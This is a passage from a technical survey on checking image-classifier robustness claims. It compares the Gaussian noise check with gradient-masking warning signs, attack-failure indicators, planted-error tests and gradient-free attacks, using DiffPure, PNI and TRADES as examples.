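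At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet-type images, the attack fooled DiffPure on 63.6% of images and the eight defenses on 79.5% on average. An attack on the classifier without any cleaner fooled DiffPure on only 6.0%. Adversarial images that still fool the classifier after one good cleaner has processed them therefore often do so after other cleaners too, unlike ordinary adversarial examples. The attack never used DiffPure's gradient, so gradient masking in DiffPure cannot have affected the result.

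Wang and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect among adversarially trained classifiers, where attacks on one classifier also worked on another for 5.8% of images on average. They did not test whether attacks on purification also work on adversarially trained classifiers or the reverse, so "shared" here means shared within each type of defense.

These results suggest that good cleaners all preserve certain kinds of small changes to the input. Random noise almost never contains such a change in a form that the cleaner keeps, so a better denoiser can further reduce error under random noise and still leave these changes available to an attacker.

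### The same denoiser inside randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can use the same kind of denoiser. The base classifier is then a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, as in DiffPure. According to Yuezhang and Wei, Carlini and co-authors found in 2022 that this combination gives useful certified robustness.

Dividing DiffPure's noisy image by √α gives x plus Gaussian noise of level σ, which is the input that randomized smoothing gives its base classifier. A majority vote over many runs of DiffPure is therefore a smoothed classifier with certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability that a single run gives the top label. The randomness in the denoising steps doesn't affect the proof of this radius, because p already includes it.

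With σ = 0.17 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.39. Even if 100,000 runs all gave the same label, a tester could certify a radius of only about 0.64. The original claim for DiffPure covered ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The proof is therefore consistent with the finding that attacks defeat majority votes, because the attacker in those tests can move the image well beyond the distance for which low noise error guarantees anything. Certifying a distance of 1.74 with the same number of runs would take noise with σ of at least 0.46, which hides much more of the image.

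A single run of DiffPure has a weaker guarantee. If p is 0.99, an attacker who moves the image by 0.2 can, in the worst case, reduce the chance of a correct label to 87%, and moving it by 0.5 can reduce the chance to about 26%. Real classifiers usually do better than this, which may help explain why the ℓ2 result at a budget of 0.5 held up better than the ℓ∞ result.

The robustness claim for smoothing thus covers only the ℓ2 distance that follows from p. The noise check uses an average over the test set as evidence about much larger changes. That inference assumes flat boundaries, and the cleaner breaks this assumption.

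### Fairer versions of the check

One remedy is noise that the cleaner was not built to remove. The tester could add the same random number to every pixel in a 4-by-4 block, with a separate number for each block and color. The half-space argument still applies, because noise with covariance matrix Σ moves the image toward a flat boundary with unit normal u by a normally distributed amount with variance uᵀΣu. For block noise of level σ, the standard deviation is 4σ if u is constant within each block, zero if its values cancel within each block, and about σ if u is a random direction. Block noise looks more like part of the picture, so a denoiser that expects independent noise is more likely to leave it in place.

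This version of the test comes from the theory, not from a published test on purification. It also risks more false alarms, because a cleaner might stop small attacks but fail on heavy block noise. A tester should first confirm that adversarially trained classifiers pass the test. Color changes would be a poor choice, since Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to color and that DiffPure cannot handle color-related damage.

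Another option is to measure how noise error changes with σ. The adaptive denoiser in the example above has the same noise error, 0.003%, at σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The half-space formula therefore gives distances of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, which cannot all be right. Some increase in the estimated distance is normal because images differ in their distance from the boundary. In the earlier example, where half the test images are at distance 0.1 and half at 0.5, the estimates are 0.14, 0.20 and 0.27 at the same three levels. But an estimate that grows in proportion to σ suggests that the cleaner is adapting to the noise. This comparison is also untested on real defenses, and for DiffPure it would need noise well above the level the defense itself adds.

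Yuezhang and Wei did try a test close to the noise check. They fixed the random numbers in a diffusion-based cleaner, added small uniform noise to the input and measured how much the cleaner shrank it:

compression rate = ‖g(x + z) − g(x)‖ / ‖z‖

This takes no gradients. They compared the rate with accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, again with fixed random numbers, for three ways of running the diffusion model. The results for two of them were:

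| Noising steps | DiffPure's method: rate | Accuracy under attack | No added noise at the start: rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.177 | 43.0% |

The more a cleaner shrank random noise, the more robust the system was, and the results from all three methods lay close to a single curve. So a measurement with random noise can predict the robustness of a purification defense, at least among closely related ones. This measurement probably works better here than noise error would, because it uses small noise and measures the change in the cleaned picture directly. It therefore detects noise that remains after cleaning even when the classifier still gives the correct label.

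The compression rate is an average over random directions, and an attacker would choose the direction that the cleaner shrinks least. Yuezhang and Wei find that diffusion models largely preserve changes that lead from one natural-looking image to another. A cleaner could also get a perfect rate of zero by returning the same picture for every input, so the tester has to check clean accuracy as well. Wang and colleagues also probed cleaners by randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 16/255, but they used the responses to compare cleaners with each other and did not count classification errors.

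A tester could combine the compression rate with an ordinary noise check on the classifier. The tester would add noise after the cleaner instead of before it, use the half-space formula to estimate the distance from the cleaned picture to the nearest error of f, and divide that distance by the compression rate. If the distance is 0.23 and the rate is 0.231, the estimated adversarial distance for the whole system is about 1.0. The attacked images in Yuezhang and Wei's tests were about 1.08 from the originals, so the estimate would correctly place such an image within the attacker's reach. Yuezhang and Wei have tested the cleaner's part of this method, but the combined estimate is still a proposal. It would be too high wherever the attacker finds a direction that the cleaner shrinks less than average.

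## How the check compares with other tests for misleading robustness results

### The noise check in the 2019 checklist

Within weeks of Ford and colleagues proposing the noise test, Carlini and colleagues included it in a February 2019 checklist for evaluating defenses. The checklist sorts problems into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. Failing to run an adaptive attack is a severe flaw, which can invalidate a robustness claim completely. The noise test, which uses Gaussian noise of increasing size, is listed under common pitfalls and applies only to defenses that claim to improve robustness in general. A defense built for one kind of attack, such as adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes, doesn't have to pass it.

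Ford and colleagues went further, telling readers to be highly skeptical of any defense that improves only accuracy under attack. Their rule would cast doubt on Mądry's MNIST network, which resists ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 but does badly in noise. The checklist doesn't require the noise check for this network, because the main claim made for it covers only ℓ∞ changes. The checklist is fairer in this case, but most defenses are claimed to work only in one particular norm, so a designer who followed the checklist exactly would seldom have to run the noise check.

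Carlini and colleagues also hold that an attack outside a defense's stated budget does not break the defense, even if the finding is useful. Large noise is always far outside the budget, so by this standard a failed noise check is only a reason to examine the attacks more closely. They call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some worthless defenses probably satisfy every item, and some of the strongest, including Mądry's, fail at least one. Still, Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several failed evaluations they knew of.

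### Warning signs in the results of attacks

The five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018 are more widely used. As Popovic and colleagues list them, a tester should suspect masked gradients if:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones;
- attacks that see only the model's outputs succeed more often than attacks with full access;
- attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed;
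- random sampling finds adversarial examples;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Most of these signs rest on the fact that an attacker with more steps, more information or a larger budget can do everything a weaker attacker can. If the stronger attack does worse, its search has gone wrong. Some results are impossible, such as accuracy better than guessing under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image plain gray.

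The signs can be very clear. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. None had a defense, yet under a standard attack the accuracy of one, a ResNet-20, rose from 16.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image.

The cause was limited numerical precision. For one image, the network's two output scores were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong label was about 10⁻⁴³. The computer rounded this to zero, which made the gradient exactly zero. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked the difference between the two scores instead, accuracy fell to 0% at every budget they tried.

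They also trained the same kind of network on an easier set of ballot images, without borderline marks. The standard attack left its accuracy at 100% at every budget, which is again impossible at 255/255. But the better attack also left it at 100% at 8/255 and 99.5% at 16/255. The warning signs correctly show that the standard attack is broken in both cases, but not which network has errors close to its images. Error under noise might show that. The usual noise check doesn't apply, because there is no defended model to compare with an undefended one, but a tester could compare the two networks' error rates under noise.

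### A defense that shows none of the signs

The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. Popovic and colleagues give the counterexample of Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or internal outputs and learns how strong the noise should be. PNI's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

PNI also uses adversarial training, so Popovic and colleagues compared it with the same adversarially trained network without the noise. They used 100 ImageNet classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

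| Network | Clean | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD | Ten-step PGD, averaged over 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 78.1% | 61.7% | 50.9% | |
| With PNI, one noise strength per layer | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| With PNI, one noise strength per weight | 79.8% | 72.4% | 63.4% | 48.0% |

PNI seemed to add about 10 points of robustness, but when the attack averaged its gradients over the noise, the networks with PNI were less robust than the one without it. All five versions of PNI tested on this network showed the same reversal, as did three versions tested on a different type of network. The remaining robustness of 44.5% or 48.0% is probably due to the adversarial training.

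The signs did not reveal this because they rely on comparing attacks with one another, and the injected noise weakened all the attacks being compared. PGD still did better than the one-step attack, as it should. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged attacks to the test, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

### Searching without gradients

Like the noise check, random search within the budget doesn't use gradients. The checklist recommends trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If any of them causes an error that the main attack missed, the attack is certainly too weak, but the tester learns almost nothing from finding no errors, because small random noise rarely causes one even in an undefended classifier. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with random points far from the image and moving closer each time one is misclassified. The early part of that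 search resembles a noise check on a single image, but the search becomes ineffective as it approaches the budget.

Gradient-free attacks search more effectively than random noise because they use the classifier's output scores, or only its final label, to guide the search. Such an attack should almost never succeed on an image where a gradient-based attack fails, so Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two image by image. They name randomized classifiers as the main case where gradient-free attacks do badly.

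A gradient-free attack exposed masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. TRADES minimizes the error on clean images plus β times the largest change in the classifier's predictions that an attacker can cause. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and found that two runs with identical settings but different random seeds could end very differently:

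| Training run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack (gradient-free) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A designer who chose between these networks by accuracy under PGD would have picked the one with half the robustness. The masking depended on the training settings. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, it occurred in all ten runs with batches of 128 images, in seven of ten with batches of 256, and in none with batches of 512. With β = 1, it occurred in every run.

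The noise check would probably not have caught this. Even the masked network has some real robustness, so its noise error is likely to be lower than an undefended network's. Comparing the two runs would be a more sensitive test, but Li and colleagues do not include noise error in their comparison. The remedy they recommend when masking appears, adding Gaussian noise to the training images, would also interfere with the check because it lowers noise error by itself.

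To detect masking during training, they use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). At the point x′ where the attack stopped, it is

FOSC = maximum over points v within the budget of (v − x′) · (gradient of L at x′)

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) uses the gradient to estimate how much more the loss could rise within the perturbation budget. A large value means that the attack stopped too early or that its gradients were misleading. However, FOSC is zero both for a perfect attack and when the gradient is exactly zero, so it would miss the failure in the ballot classifiers.

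### Watching the attack for known failures

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated the search for such problems with six indicators:

| Indicator | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image |
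| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one |
| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the attack's total progress comes in its last ten steps |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the stand-in model used for the attack but not the defended model |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget |

Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. Like the noise check, the indicator for unstable predictions uses random points, but it samples them extremely close to the image and measures changes in loss instead of errors.

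The indicators were tested on seven published defenses, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Those evaluations had reported accuracies between 32% and 95%, and repairing the attacks lowered them all to 9% or less. Neither an undefended network nor an adversarially trained one triggered any indicator. The indicators were also used on two malware detectors and a speech-recognition model, whereas the evidence for the noise check comes from images.

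The indicators are harder to interpret on models that seem robust. Pintor and colleagues attacked six such models, five of them from RobustBench. Attacks without a budget failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models and on all ten for the sixth. They concluded that all six robustness figures were unreliable. That may be too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from an image may still search well within a budget of 8/255. They also note that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered.

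### Planting errors for the attack to find

A more direct way to test an attack is to run it on a model that certainly has errors within the budget. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model from the defense itself. For each test image, they take these steps:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
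2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one that has only two labels.
3. Train the new layer to give one label to the clean image and the inner points, and the other label to the points at the limit.
4. If the layer separates the two groups perfectly, run the original attack on the new network.

Every point at the limit is then an adversarial example, so an adequate attack should find an error near almost every image. Zimmermann and colleagues require success on 95% of images. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack had. If the random search does nearly as well, the planted errors are too easy to find and the test has little value.

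Zimmermann and colleagues applied their test to thirteen published defenses whose original evaluations were too weak. Several of these defenses are also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. Eleven of the evaluations failed the test. One was for a defense that nobody had yet broken, with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The evaluation's attack found the planted error for only 4% of images, because a mistake in the code let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted error and reduced the real defense's accuracy to 1% or less. This result is stronger than any published for the noise check.

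The active test also wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had set it to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it corrected the classifier's mistake on some mislabeled images. This flaw had no effect in the test, where the predicted and true labels are always the same. In the other evaluation, random search found more than 75% of the planted errors, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

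Failing the active test shows only that the attack can't distinguish a robust model from a vulnerable one, not that the defense is weak. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses still failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks may exist.

### What a test without gradients or attacks can add

| Test | What it examines | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
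| Noise check | Errors in large noise, with and without the defense | 10,000 classifier runs per noise level for each model | Errors that noise rarely hits |
| Five warning signs | Whether stronger attacks do better than weaker ones | Several attacks at several budgets | Problems that weaken all the attacks |
| Random search within the budget | Errors near single images | 30 million runs for 100 images with 300,000 tries each | Nearly all errors |
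| Gradient-free attack | Errors near single images | Often more than 100,000 runs per image | Errors of randomized classifiers |
| Indicators of attack failure | The progress of a gradient-based attack | Small, once the attack is running | Failures of a kind not yet known |
| Active test | Whether an attack finds planted errors | A new last layer and another attack for each image | Mistakes in how evaluators use the attack |

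The noise check is the only one of these tests that needs no attack or search, so mistakes in an attack cannot affect it. The evaluators who gave their attack the wrong label would still have measured noise error correctly. The check also avoids a problem that Tramèr and colleagues found in many evaluations, where the attack maximizes a loss that doesn't reliably indicate whether the classifier makes an error. Such an attack can fail even if it finds the highest possible loss.

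This independence matters most when several attacks share a weakness, as they did with PNI. But PNI might have passed the noise check too. With one noise strength per layer, PNI labeled 82.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.1% for the network without it. That advantage could easily hide a loss of six points in robustness, and training with internal noise might also make the network more accurate under external noise. Popovic and colleagues don't report error rates under noise that would settle this. The noise check is better suited to large claims, such as a rise from 0% to 60%, than to small gains over an already robust network.

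If a defense fails the noise check, its designer can use the indicators or the active test to find out whether the attack was too weak. If the attack passes those tests, the failed check is more likely to be a false alarm, though the designer still can't rule out a better attack.

### What recent papers report

Designers now report many more tests than they did in 2018, but they don't always include noise error. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place four small filters in front of an unchanged ImageNet classifier and train the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which is meant to make averaged gradients less useful to an attacker. They report results for AutoAttack and for a gradient-free attack, as well as for attacks that average over the defense's randomness and attacks that replace the filters' gradients with an approximation. They also include two checks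 for masking and a plot of the loss near an image. Their main results don't include noise error.

Their check of the gradient doesn't confirm that it is accurate. They compared the slope that the gradient predicts in a random direction with the slope they measured by moving the image slightly in that direction, and found a median difference of about 0.005 to 0.008. The gradient had a median length of 1.67, so in a random direction among the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, the slope should be only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The difference is at least as large as the slope itself. The loss plot also covers too small a region to be reassuring. It includes only points within a Euclidean distance of 0.017 from the image, while an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have a Euclidean length of 6.1.

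Noise error could help explain one of Guesmi and Shafique's comparisons. When they trained the filters without the parts of the loss that make gradients disagree, one network had 3.7% accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack. With those parts, it had 53.8%. Accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the filters hardly changed, at 75.7% and 76.2%. Either the nearest errors moved much further from the images, or the attack became much worse at finding them. If the errors moved, noise error should also have fallen, which a tester could check by running both versions on the same noisy images.

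The ballot study's main results also omit noise error, but Stalder and colleagues reported it in 2026. These papers are too few to show how common it is to report or omit it.

Other quick screening tests are now alternatives to the noise check. Talluri's AUTO-ART, a testing framework from 2026, screens models with FOSC and a score called RDI before it runs computationally intensive attacks. RDI measures how a network's internal features are separated and takes about a thirtieth of the time of an attack. It ranked CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. Of the cases that the screen flagged, 92% did involve masked gradients, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screen missed. Talluri also notes that RDI had originally been tested only on convolutional networks, so its value for other kinds of classifier is uncertain.
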